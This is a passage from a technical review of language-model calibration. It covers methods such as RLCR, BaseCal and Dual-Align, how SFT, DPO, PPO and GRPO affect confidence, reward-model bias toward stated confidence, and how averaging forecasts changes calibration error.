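CALM improved the calibration of all four models, but Mistral lost eight points of accuracy. The results for Llama and Mistral varied considerably between training runs. When Jin and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions like those in the test, temperature scaling calibrated Llama and Mistral much better than CALM did, with ECEs of 0.022 and 0.056 compared with 0.175 and 0.253.

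On open-ended questions, confidence was measured by how often an answer appeared among a model's samples. Training used one set of factual questions, and testing used TriviaQA. The average calibration error fell from 0.085 to 0.067, mostly because of improvements in Vicuna and Mistral. The other two models barely changed.

The method's weakness is that entropy doesn't measure whether the model is right. Increasing entropy improves the calibration of an overconfident model up to a point, then makes it underconfident. The outer problem doesn't use correct answers, but Jin and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the lowest ECE, which can't be computed without correct answers.

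### Paying a model for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues put calibration into the reward itself. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons, gives an answer, analyses its uncertainty and writes a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

The first term is the usual RLVR reward and the second is a Brier penalty. At 90% confidence, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.99 and a wrong one gets −0.81.

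To see why honesty pays, suppose the answer has a probability *p* of being correct. The expected Brier penalty is $(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$, so the expected reward is

$$p-(q-p)^2-p(1-p)=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

For any answer, the expected score is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*, the probability that the answer is correct. The expected score is then *p*², which grows with *p*. The model therefore scores best by also choosing the answer most likely to be correct, so it doesn't have to trade accuracy for calibration.

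This depends on having both terms. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence and receive no penalty, while an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would receive an average penalty of 0.24. Replacing the Brier penalty with log loss brings the problem back even with the reward for correctness, because an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right then scores 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, below the zero for a deliberately wrong one. Damani and colleagues proved that a proper scoring rule works here if the reward for a correct answer is large enough to cover the biggest possible difference in penalty between being right and being wrong at the same confidence. That difference is at most 1 for the Brier score but has no limit for log loss.

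They trained one set of models on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, removing one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of them so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They trained another set on 15,000 mathematics problems. The new tasks included trivia, science and commonsense questions:

| Training | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | Accuracy, new tasks | ECE, new tasks |
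|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (HotpotQA comparison) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR on HotpotQA | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR on HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None (mathematics comparison) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| RLVR on mathematics | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| RLCR on mathematics | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR was almost as accurate as RLVR on the trained tasks and had roughly half its ECE on new ones. But RLCR's ECE on the new tasks was still above 0.20, which is large.

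The RLCR prompt includes instructions to analyse uncertainty and the RLVR prompt doesn't, so part of the gain could have come from the prompt. Giving the RLVR model the same instructions lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis, so most of the gain came from the reward.

On HotpotQA, a much simpler correction would have achieved most of the same improvement. The RLVR model is right 63% of the time, so replacing all its stated probabilities with 63% would bring the ECE close to zero and lower the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.23. RLCR reached 0.21 because its confidence also carries some information about which answers are right. No correction could recover that information from the RLVR model, which is equally certain of every answer.

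A fairer comparison for RLCR is a second model trained to judge the RLVR model's answers. In one version, this judge had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the new tasks, close to RLCR. After training on mathematics, it matched RLCR on the trained task (0.10) but did worse on new ones (0.33 versus RLCR's 0.25). Using this judge also requires running two large models.

### The pretrained model as a reference

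Labels are expensive to collect, and labels for one kind of question may not help calibrate a model on another. If pretraining calibrates a model and post-training makes its calibration worse, the pretrained version could replace labels as the reference for recalibrating the post-trained one.

Tan and colleagues tried this in two ways. The simpler one, BaseCal-ReEval, passes the post-trained model's answer to its pretrained version and uses the average probability that the pretrained model gives to the answer's tokens. This requires running two models for every answer. BaseCal-Proj avoids that by learning a linear map from the post-trained model's last internal state to the pretrained model's. At test time it needs only this map and the pretrained model's output layer. Training the map requires questions but not their correct answers.

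They tested re-evaluation and the linear map on three post-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and five datasets. The average ECE fell from 0.370 to 0.164 with re-evaluation and to 0.186 with the linear map, compared with 0.087 for temperature scaling with labels from the same dataset. The results were also uneven. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, re-evaluation cut the ECE from 0.173 to 0.031 on TriviaQA, but only from 0.453 to 0.246 on Natural Questions.

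Temperature scaling fitted on labels seems to have a lower error on new datasets than the linear map, even though it transfers badly. Tan and colleagues emphasize that the linear map transfers with almost no loss, but for the Llama model on the four open-ended datasets, its average ECE was already 0.20 when trained on questions from the same dataset. Temperature scaling averaged 0.06, and its loss of 0.089 on new datasets would raise that to about 0.15.

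Another approach, used by an earlier method called DACA, is to choose the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the pretrained model's. DACA uses only questions on which the two models choose the same option. When they disagree, the pretrained model gives the post-trained model's answer a low probability, so matching it would make the post-trained model underconfident even if post-training had taught it the right answer.

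*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* describes a successor, Dual-Align, that also uses the disagreements. It reads off each model's preferred option after every layer and finds the layer where the two models diverge most sharply. From there on, it measures how evenly the strength of the model's preference is spread over the remaining layers. Post-trained models have unusually low values on this measure when they are extremely confident. Dual-Align chooses a temperature that brings the values closer to the pretrained model's, and it gives this goal more weight on questions where the models diverge sharply. On MMLU, the post-trained versions of three models had these ECEs:

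| Model | No correction | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

Dual-Align came close to temperature scaling with labels and matched it on two of the models. Copying the pretrained model's final probabilities on all questions improved calibration only a little, with an ECE of 0.103 for Llama, so much of Dual-Align's gain comes from comparing layers.

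All these methods rely on pretrained models being calibrated, so they can fail where that isn't true. BaseCal and Dual-Align did well on multiple-choice questions and short answers, where the evidence that pretrained models are calibrated is strongest. The evidence is weakest for models that reason in writing. Zollo and colleagues report that confidence taken from the pretrained model was poorly calibrated in their tests on such models, perhaps because the reasoning had already named the answer. Developers also need access to the pretrained model, which many companies don't release.

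Zollo and colleagues use agreement between replies instead of labels or the pretrained model. For each question, they sample two replies from the reasoning model and record whether the answers match. Isotonic regression converts the token probability of a single reply into the chance that a second reply would agree with it. Over 36 combinations of models and datasets, this reduced the average ECE from 0.197 to 0.069. But when they fitted the correction on one mathematics dataset and tested it on another, the ECE was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 for the uncorrected token probabilities. The method also fails if a model keeps repeating the same wrong answer, because the replies then agree and the confidence stays high.

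## Which kinds of fine-tuning keep calibration and which lose it

Whether a model stays calibrated through fine-tuning depends on the training objective. If it does, the developer doesn't need to correct its calibration afterwards. Nearly all the experiments on this question start from models that have already been through post-training, so they provide little evidence about models that have only been pretrained.

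### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT can lose calibration even though it uses the same log loss as pretraining. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards calibrated probabilities, but only on the examples it scores. A fine-tuning set may have only a few hundred or a few thousand examples, and developers often train on it several times. The model then memorizes many of the answers, and log loss rewards it for giving them probabilities close to 100%, even if that makes it overconfident on new examples.

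Suppose that after several passes over the training data, a model assigns 99% probability to the right answer to every training question, so its training loss is 0.01. On new questions, it assigns 97% probability to each of its answers, but only 82% of them are right. If we score each answer only as right or wrong, its overconfidence raises its log loss on the new questions from 0.47, which it would get by assigning 82%, to 0.66, but this doesn't show up in the training loss.

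Fine-tuning on questions the model can already answer can also worsen calibration. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested an instruction-tuned Llama3-8B on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They used the model's replies over repeated attempts to judge which training questions it already knew, then fine-tuned it on six mixtures of equal size, from all unknown to all known. Calibration got worse as the share of known questions rose, both on OpenBookQA and on two other question sets, and was already worse with one known question in five than with none.

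When the model was trained on questions whose answers it already knew, its accuracy on the test set stopped improving after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept climbing. When it was trained on questions whose answers it didn't know, accuracy and confidence rose together. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the model trained on known answers averaged above 85% confidence on both its right and wrong answers.

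Wang and colleagues suggest that known questions lie close to what the model learned in pretraining, so its confidence in them grows quickly. Sorting questions by whether the model knows them could produce the same pattern. Known questions are by definition ones the model nearly always gets right, so log loss on them is lowest when the model is nearly certain. On unknown questions the model's first choice is usually wrong, so the loss falls when the model becomes less sure of it. Sorting can't be the whole explanation, though, because the team also found considerable overconfidence after ordinary SFT on unsorted datasets.

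Removing 25% of the known questions improved calibration on one dataset and worsened it on another, so leaving them out isn't a dependable remedy. The team's own method, CogCalib, keeps every question but penalizes high confidence on the known ones. One such penalty is label smoothing, which lowers the target for the right answer to slightly below 100%. CogCalib treats an example as known if the model's log loss on it is below a threshold, which the method re-estimates during training. It cut Llama3-8B's ECE by an average of 57% compared with ordinary SFT.

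### Preference tuning and collapsed probabilities

DPO also uses a log loss, but it scores a different prediction. Take a prompt with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, and let *r(y)* be the probability the model now gives to an answer divided by the probability it gave before DPO. The loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{r(y_w)}{r(y_l)}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant that the developer chooses. The value of σ is the model's implied probability that a rater prefers $y_w$. DPO can therefore yield calibrated predictions of raters' choices while it distorts the probabilities of the answers themselves.

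The distortion can be enormous. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the model initially gives them equal probability. The loss is lowest when the implied preference is also 70%, which requires β log(*r*(A)/*r*(B)) to equal 0.847. With the β of 0.05 used in *Know When You're Wrong*, the model must then make A about 23 million times as likely as B. If the data contain only one rater's choice for each pair, as is common, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the gap widens. In practice, training stops long before the gap gets this large, but it does widen the gap.

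Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, describe this as *preference collapse*, in which the tuned model favours the preferred answer more strongly than raters do. They argue that the effect extends to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts almost all its probability on one option whether or not it is right. The preference-tuned models they tested had ECEs between 0.142 and 0.201.

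Their remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning, is in its simplest form more SFT, with multiple-choice questions as prompts and the correct letter as the target. A variant also trains on the text of the question. This greatly reduces the model's overconfidence in wrong answers and slightly raises its confidence in right ones. With these methods, the ECEs fell to between 0.024 and 0.065.

When the team kept fine-tuning to raise accuracy, however, calibration got worse. They explain this with two regimes, separated by the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero. Below that accuracy, a model is *calibratable*, meaning that its calibration error could be removed without lowering its accuracy, while above it a model is *non-calibratable* and some calibration error has to remain. For non-calibratable models, they add a second term to the loss. They group the training questions by the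 model's confidence, calculate the share of each group that the model gets right, and train the model toward those shares as well as toward the correct letters.

The regimes describe what this kind of fine-tuning achieves better than they describe what is possible. Any model that beats chance could bring the ECE of its confidence to zero, without changing its answers, by assigning its overall accuracy as the probability of every option it chooses. The claim therefore holds only as an observation about training, where, past some point, more passes over the correct answer letters increase both accuracy and overconfidence.

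### Reward models that favour confident answers

RLHF can also affect the confidence that a model states in words. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, traced part of this effect to the reward model. They used RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is better, and appended a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer. The numbers were random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. One widely available reward model, ArmoRM, scored the pairs as follows:

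| Pair | Higher score for the confident answer | Higher score for the unconfident answer |
|---|---|---|
| The same good answer twice | 2,884 | 89 |
| The same bad answer twice | 2,598 | 374 |
| A confident bad answer and an unconfident good one | 1,754 | 1,198 |

The middle row is the clearest evidence of bias, since a bad answer should get low confidence. Without a confidence line, ArmoRM scored the good answer higher in 2,737 pairs and the bad one higher in 231, so the random numbers reversed most of its judgments. A DPO model used as a reward model had a milder bias (1,755 to 1,222 on the bad answers).

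Leng and colleagues propose two changes to PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. *PPO-M* retrains the reward model on answers with confidence lines, so that high confidence raises the score of a good answer and lowers the score of a bad one. *PPO-C* keeps the reward model but hides the confidence line from it. If the answer alone gets the score $\hat r$, the running average of such scores is $\Delta r$, and the model stated a confidence *s* between 0 and 1, the reward is

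$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\Delta r)(s-0.5)$$

If the running average is 1, an answer that scores 2 gains a point when the model stated full confidence and loses a point when it stated zero confidence. The reverse is true for an answer that scores 0.

They trained two models that had been through SFT and tested their stated confidence on six sets of questions. As a control, they also ran PPO with the usual reward model on prompts of which some asked for a confidence statement. Averaging their results over the six sets gives these ECEs:

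| Model and answer style | SFT | PPO | PPO with confidence prompts | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, immediate answer | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Llama3-8B, reasoning first | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B, immediate answer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Mistral-7B, reasoning first | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

Ordinary PPO had a lower ECE than SFT in 13 of the 24 comparisons reported by Leng and colleagues, often because accuracy had risen. These results don't support their claim that PPO degrades calibration compared with SFT.

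The control run, which used PPO with confidence prompts, is better evidence that the reward model's bias matters. Afterward, Llama3-8B answered 10.46% of the GSM8K math problems correctly when it had to answer immediately. Its ECE was 0.8954, exactly the share it got wrong, and its AUROC was 0.5. It would get both values by stating full confidence in every answer. So a biased reward model can push stated confidence to the maximum when the training prompts ask for confidence, although the effect was much weaker in Mistral.

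Both remedies lowered the average error, but it remained large. PPO-C's formula helps to explain why. The reward is linear in *s*, so the best number to state is always 0 or 1. If an answer has a 60% chance of scoring a point above the average and a 40% chance of scoring a point below it, the model does best by stating full confidence. PPO-C removes the reward model's bias toward confidence without replacing it with a proper scoring rule.

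### A reward for correct answers

RLVR needs no reward model, so it avoids that bias. The trouble lies in the reward itself, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose a model can't tell the questions in some group apart, and that answer A is right for 50% of them, B for 30% and C for 20%. Here is how three ways of answering would fare:

| Probability of A, B and C | Expected reward | Average log loss |
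|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.38 | 1.03 |
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 0.46 | 1.28 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.50 | Infinite |

The calibrated model in the top row has the best log loss and the worst reward, while complete certainty in A earns the most.

The usual algorithm for RLVR is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It samples several responses to the same question and gives each an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight responses are right, each right one has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the others. The advantages are all zero only if the responses are all right or all wrong, so training keeps pushing the model toward one answer on questions where it is divided.

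In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) state as a theorem that the best policy for this reward puts all its probability on a single correct response. Their proof, in the appendix, shows only that any mixture of correct responses earns the full reward. RLVR therefore doesn't require a model to put all its probability on one wording, but it also doesn't reward leaving any probability on answers that turned out wrong in training. The resulting certainty can carry over to new questions on which the model is less reliable.

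They tested this with Qwen3-8B, using its mode without extended thinking. They call it the base model, though it is a post-trained one. After GRPO on mathematics problems, it had these average results on five sets of test problems:

| Confidence measure | Accuracy | ECE | Error where overconfident | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probability, after | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
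| Stated, before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated, after | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

The evidence that RLVR made the model more overconfident comes mainly from its token probabilities. On one set of competition problems, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. ECE still fell, because accuracy rose as well. To measure overconfidence alone, Ma and colleagues use a version of ECE that adds up only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, and this rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By their formula, however, this error can't exceed the ECE on the same bins, which was 0.248. They must have calculated it differently, perhaps by dividing by the number of answers in the overconfident bins alone. If so, the gap in those bins grew, but the figure doesn't reflect how many answers were in them. The drop in AUROC is easier to interpret. It means that, after training,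 both measures of confidence were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Their explanation is that training for correctness can conflict with calibration. If a model's more confident responses are more often right, then making right responses more likely also raises average confidence, and a model that is already overconfident moves further from calibration. Their method, DCPO, therefore applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and the answer, and a second reward only to the confidence statement that follows. DCPO reached an ECE of 0.128 with an accuracy of 60.8%. In the same tests, RLCR, which combines correctness and a Brier penalty in one reward, had an ECE of 0.139 but an accuracy of only 56.5%.

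DCPO's second reward isn't proper either. It penalizes the absolute gap between the stated confidence and a target halfway between the group's success rate and the outcome of the individual answer. A model that is right 70% of the time on a question gets a target of 85% when it is right and 35% when it is wrong, so it does best by always stating 85%.

### Does reasoning explain the conflict?

Even before RLVR, every model that Ma and colleagues examined had an ECE above 0.3 on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. This seems to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that pretraining calibrates a model. One reason is that Qwen3-8B had already been post-trained. Another may be that it wrote out a solution before answering.

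In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues at Amazon measured the answer confidence of three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They sampled 64 responses with reasoning per question from models that had not yet had their RLVR training. The questions came from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and from a content moderation task of labeling prompts as safe or unsafe. The token for the final answer had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to nearly 100% of responses, depending on the model and the task, whether or not the answer was right.

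They then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. Evidently, the final token just repeats the conclusion of the reasoning, and its probability doesn't indicate how far to trust that conclusion.

Reasoning thus explains why the answer token has a probability near 1 even before RLVR, however often the model samples that answer. It doesn't explain overconfidence in general, because Nakkiran and colleagues, who measured confidence by sampled frequency, found that pretrained models were underconfident when they reasoned. Ma and colleagues define confidence differently, as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. But for a 1,000-token solution to have a product of 0.88, the average token would need a probability of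 0.9999. Their figures are more likely to be averages per token, which measure how predictable the text is.

The two sets of results are compatible because the models were trained differently and the researchers measured different probabilities. A direct test would compare one model's sampled frequencies before and after RLVR, with and without reasoning. Given how RLVR works, those frequencies should also become more extreme.

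### SFT and reinforcement learning on the same questions

Yaldiz and colleagues also trained each Qwen3 model in two ways on the same 500 examples from CommonsenseQA:

| Model | Accuracy and ECE before | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.5%, 0.30 | 68.6%, 0.07 | 73.7%, 0.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.0%, 0.21 | 79.1%, 0.09 | 81.8%, 0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5%, 0.17 | 81.3%, 0.06 | 83.8%, 0.15 |

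After GRPO, the ECE is still close to the share of wrong answers in every row, so the small improvement in calibration came from higher accuracy. SFT improved calibration a lot, and the improvement carried over to questions from other datasets, but accuracy was lower.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss, because the SFT models answered immediately while the GRPO models reasoned first. The GRPO models then copied the conclusion of their reasoning into their answer, which would have kept their token probabilities high under almost any loss.

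*Know When You're Wrong* comes closer to a fair comparison of fine-tuning methods because it trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT, GRPO and DPO on the same questions from seven tasks. For classification tasks, it measured confidence as the probability the model gave its chosen label. For mathematics and trivia, it asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

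| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

SFT appears to have repaired the model's confidence, while GRPO and DPO did not. According to the abstract, GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but the averages support this only for DPO on AUROC. GRPO slightly improved the model on both measures. The starting model's own post-training had ended with GRPO, so most of the damage may already have been there.

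The trivia results give a remarkably clear view of what GRPO did. The researchers sorted the model's answers into ten equal groups by confidence. Four groups from the middle of the range show the difference:

| Group | Share right and confidence before | After GRPO | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 34%, 0.98 | 30%, 0.00 | 23%, 0.31 |
| 5th | 45%, 1.00 | 44%, 0.01 | 44%, 0.46 |
| 6th | 59%, 1.00 | 67%, 0.96 | 64%, 0.64 |
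| 7th | 74%, 1.00 | 79%, 1.00 | 81%, 0.78 |

GRPO gave the model a reward of 1 for a correct "Yes" or "No" and 0 for a wrong one. The model maximizes this reward by giving a firm "Yes" if the answer is more likely right than wrong, and a firm "No" otherwise. The trained model does almost exactly that, with confidence jumping from 0.01 to 0.96 as the share of right answers passes 50%. Before training, the jump came at much too low a share. GRPO moved the jump to the right place but left it abrupt, while SFT made confidence rise gradually with the share of right answers.

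The difference matters to anyone who uses a model's confidence to make decisions. In one experiment, a system looked up documents when the model's confidence in a trivia answer was below a threshold. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions that triggered a lookup rose only from 25% to 31% with the original model, but from 2% to 84% with the SFT model.

### The loss, the targets and the length of training

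Calibration after fine-tuning depends less on the type of algorithm than on which probability the loss scores. Reinforcement learning can produce calibrated confidence when its reward includes a Brier penalty, as in RLCR. DPO uses a log loss, but this doesn't protect calibration because the loss applies to raters' choices. SFT on short answers helps because its loss scores the same probability that is later read as confidence. In the Mistral lineage that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, the SFT model was better calibrated than the DPO model, which is consistent with this account.

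Even with a suitable loss, calibration depends on the training targets. In *Know When You're Wrong*, the SFT data for mathematics and trivia included the model's own right and wrong answers, labelled "Yes" and "No". This trains calibration directly, so those results aren't evidence that ordinary SFT improves it as a side effect. The classification tasks are better evidence, because the targets were the correct labels and the confidence comes from the label itself. On CommonsenseQA, the ECE fell from 0.196 to 0.014. Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned on targets that were probabilities close to those of a calibrated crowd.

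Training targets can also cause miscalibration. Yaldiz and colleagues tried to improve GRPO's calibration by adding a log loss on the answer token. The target gives 100% to the model's answer if it is right and is split evenly between all the options if it is wrong. This lowered GRPO's ECE on CommonsenseQA to between 0.11 and 0.16. But the moderation task has only two options, so if the model is right 88% of the time and can't tell which answers are wrong, the average target for its chosen label is 0.88 plus half of 0.12, or 0.94. A model that learned these targets perfectly would be overconfident by six points. The measured ECEs on that task were 0.07 to 0.09.

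Training length is the least studied of these conditions. The SFT run in *Know When You're Wrong* took 1,600 steps of 32 examples from a pool of 35,000, or about one and a half passes, which leaves little opportunity for memorization. Xiao and colleagues saw overconfidence with heavier fine-tuning. Neither experiment varied the number of passes while holding everything else fixed, so we don't yet know how many are safe. Accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with known questions, accuracy stayed flat after step 200 while confidence kept rising. Log loss on held-out questions is a better signal, because it rises when an already overconfident model becomes more confident without becoming more accurate.

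## What averaging predictions or weights does to calibration

Ensembling combines several predictions into one and, unlike fine-tuning, leaves the model unchanged. Whether this improves calibration depends on why the predictions differ. Averaging cancels some of the error when they differ by chance. But when each forecaster has information the others lack, the average is too cautious, even if every forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

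### Predictions that differ by chance

Suppose every event in a large set has a true chance of 50%, and a model gives each one 20% or 80% at random. Half of the events happen at either forecast, so every forecast is 30 points off and the RMS calibration error is 0.30. Now run the model twice on each event and take the mean. A quarter of the means are 20%, a quarter are 80%, and half are 50%, which is correct. The error falls to √(0.5 × 0.3²), or 0.21. With *n* independent runs, it is 0.30/√*n*:

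| Runs averaged | RMS calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.340 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.295 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.265 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.259 |

These runs contain no information about which events will happen, so refinement stays at 0.25 and all of the improvement in the Brier score comes from calibration. Most of it comes from the first few runs. Averaging five removes 80% of the squared error, and averaging ten removes 90%. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a forecasting system from Bridgewater AIA Labs, in which several agents search the news separately and each write a forecast. The Brier score improved sharply between one and five forecasts per question, but only modestly between five and 15.

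Averaging can't remove an error that all the runs share. If a model predicts 60% or 80% at random for events with a true chance of 50%, one run has an RMS error of 0.22. Averaging six runs reduces the error to 0.20, and adding more can't bring it below that, because the predictions are on average 20 points too high.

Shared errors are easy to find when the forecasts must add up to a known total. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, gave GPT-5.1 web search and ran it ten times on questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that keeps adding questions from prediction markets and public datasets. They also asked it about the opposite of each event and, for some questions, about a full set of mutually exclusive outcomes. In both cases the probabilities should sum to 100%. Averaging the ten runs cut the mean squared deviation from 0.047 to 0.011 for opposites,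 but only from 0.224 to 0.176 for the full sets.

If the runs were independent, averaging ten of them cut the squared noise to a tenth. On that assumption, noise accounts for about 85% of the original error on opposites but only about a quarter on full sets. Even with infinitely many runs, the probabilities in a full set would typically add up to about 40 points more or less than 100%.

### Forecasters who know different things

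In another invented set, half of the events happen, and two forecasters each see a different clue about every event. Each clue is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both forecasters give 80% when their clue points to "yes" and 20% when it points to "no", so both are perfectly calibrated.

When both give 80%, either both clues are right, which has a probability of 0.64, or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.04. The event therefore happens in 0.64/0.68, or 94%, of these cases. But the average of 80% and 80% is still 80%:

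| Forecasts | Share of events | Average forecast | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 80% | 34% | 80% | 94% |
| One 80%, one 20% | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| Both 20% | 34% | 20% | 6% |

Averaging raises the RMS calibration error from 0 to √(0.68 × 0.141²), or 0.116, but it improves the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.131 because the average separates the uncertain cases from the others. An ensemble with a better Brier score can therefore be worse calibrated than each of its members.

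Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2010 that any weighted average of calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated if the forecasts differ. The average errs toward underconfidence. Stephen Hora had published a version of this result in 2004.

Let *V* be the variance of the average forecast across events, and let *D* be how far the individual forecasts spread around that average, measured as their variance on each event and then averaged over events. If a forecaster is calibrated, the covariance between the forecasts and the outcomes equals the variance of the forecasts. All calibrated forecasters also have the same mean forecast, the base rate, so the average of their individual variances is *V* + *D*. This is also the covariance between the average forecast and the outcomes. The best straight line through the reliability diagram therefore has the slope

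$$\frac{V+D}{V}=1+\frac{D}{V}$$

Unless the forecasters always agree, *D* is positive and the line is steeper than the diagonal. The average forecasts are then too close to the base rate, which is the same as underconfidence when the base rate is 50%. In the example, *V* is 0.0612 and *D* is 0.0288, so the slope is 1.47.

Repeated runs of one language model usually differ partly by chance and partly because each run may have found different articles. If the individual runs are overconfident, averaging their predictions moves the calibration curve toward the diagonal and may move it past, making the average underconfident.

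A language model and a prediction market are more likely to draw on separate information. On 1,610 questions from a prediction market, Alur and colleagues found a Brier score of 0.126 for their system and 0.111 for the market prices. A weighted average of the two, with about two thirds of the weight on the market, scored 0.106.

### Mean, median, trimmed mean and log-odds

The ordinary mean isn't the only way to average. Suppose five runs give 60%, 70%, 70%, 80% and 99%:

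| Method | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| Median | 70% |
| Trimmed mean, without the highest and lowest | 73% |
| Mean | 76% |
| Log-odds average | 83% |

The median and the trimmed mean limit the influence of the 99% forecast. The log-odds average converts each probability to log-odds, takes the mean and converts the result back. It gives the 99% forecast more influence, because 99% is much further from 80% in log-odds than in percentage points. A single forecast of 100% would make this average 100%. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) avoids this by limiting each run's forecast to between 2% and 98%.

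There is a good argument for averaging log-odds when the forecasts are close to 0% or 100%. Suppose the right forecast is 98% and three runs give 99.7%, 98% and 87%. These forecasts are about equally spaced in log-odds, but in percentage points the lowest is much further from the middle one than the highest is, so the mean is only 95%. The median and the log-odds average are both 98%. Jonathan Baron and colleagues described this effect in 2014 as one of two reasons why averages of people's forecasts are too close to 50%. The other reason is that forecasters have separate information, which affects every method here. In the example with two clues, all four methods give 80% when both forecasters give 80%.

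In practice, the choice has made little difference to the Brier score. Alur and colleagues combined ten forecasts per question on a set of ForecastBench questions:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast, chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.1142 |
| Mean | 0.1140 |
| Median | 0.1138 |

The gain from averaging is about ten times the difference between the best and worst averaging methods. Halawi and colleagues used a slightly different trimmed mean, which also barely beat the ordinary mean. Murphy got a small further improvement by averaging log-odds.

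Having a language model combine the forecasts doesn't reliably beat taking their mean. When Alur and colleagues had a model read all ten forecasts and write its own, it scored 0.1168, worse than the mean, and its reasoning put too much weight on outliers. They did better, scoring 0.1125, with a supervisor agent that looks for disagreements and searches for facts to settle them. The supervisor's forecast replaces the mean only when it reports high confidence in the change. But in Murphy's preliminary tests on ForecastBench, a similar supervisor did worse than the mean.

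### Early ensembles of paraphrases and prompts

Researchers were combining predictions from language models before chatbots became common. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) found that T5, BART and GPT-2 were badly calibrated on question answering. One suspected cause was wording. In one example, a model gave "devoted" a probability of 0.04 as the description of a character who had practised for months, but gave "dedicated" 0.94.

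Their remedy was to translate each candidate answer into another language and back to get paraphrases, add up the probabilities of each answer's paraphrases, and rescale the totals to sum to 1. This gives the same result as averaging if every candidate has the same number of paraphrases. They report that the method improved calibration. It collects probability that the model had spread over several wordings of one answer, so it addresses a different problem from noise between runs.

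Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, varied the input instead. They gave Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model, the same classification question with different instructions or different worked examples, then combined its predictions in three ways. Suppose there are two labels, A and B, and three prompts give A probabilities of 95%, 70% and 40%:

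- The *mean* gives A 68%.
- The *majority vote* picks A and averages only the prompts that favoured it, which gives 82%.
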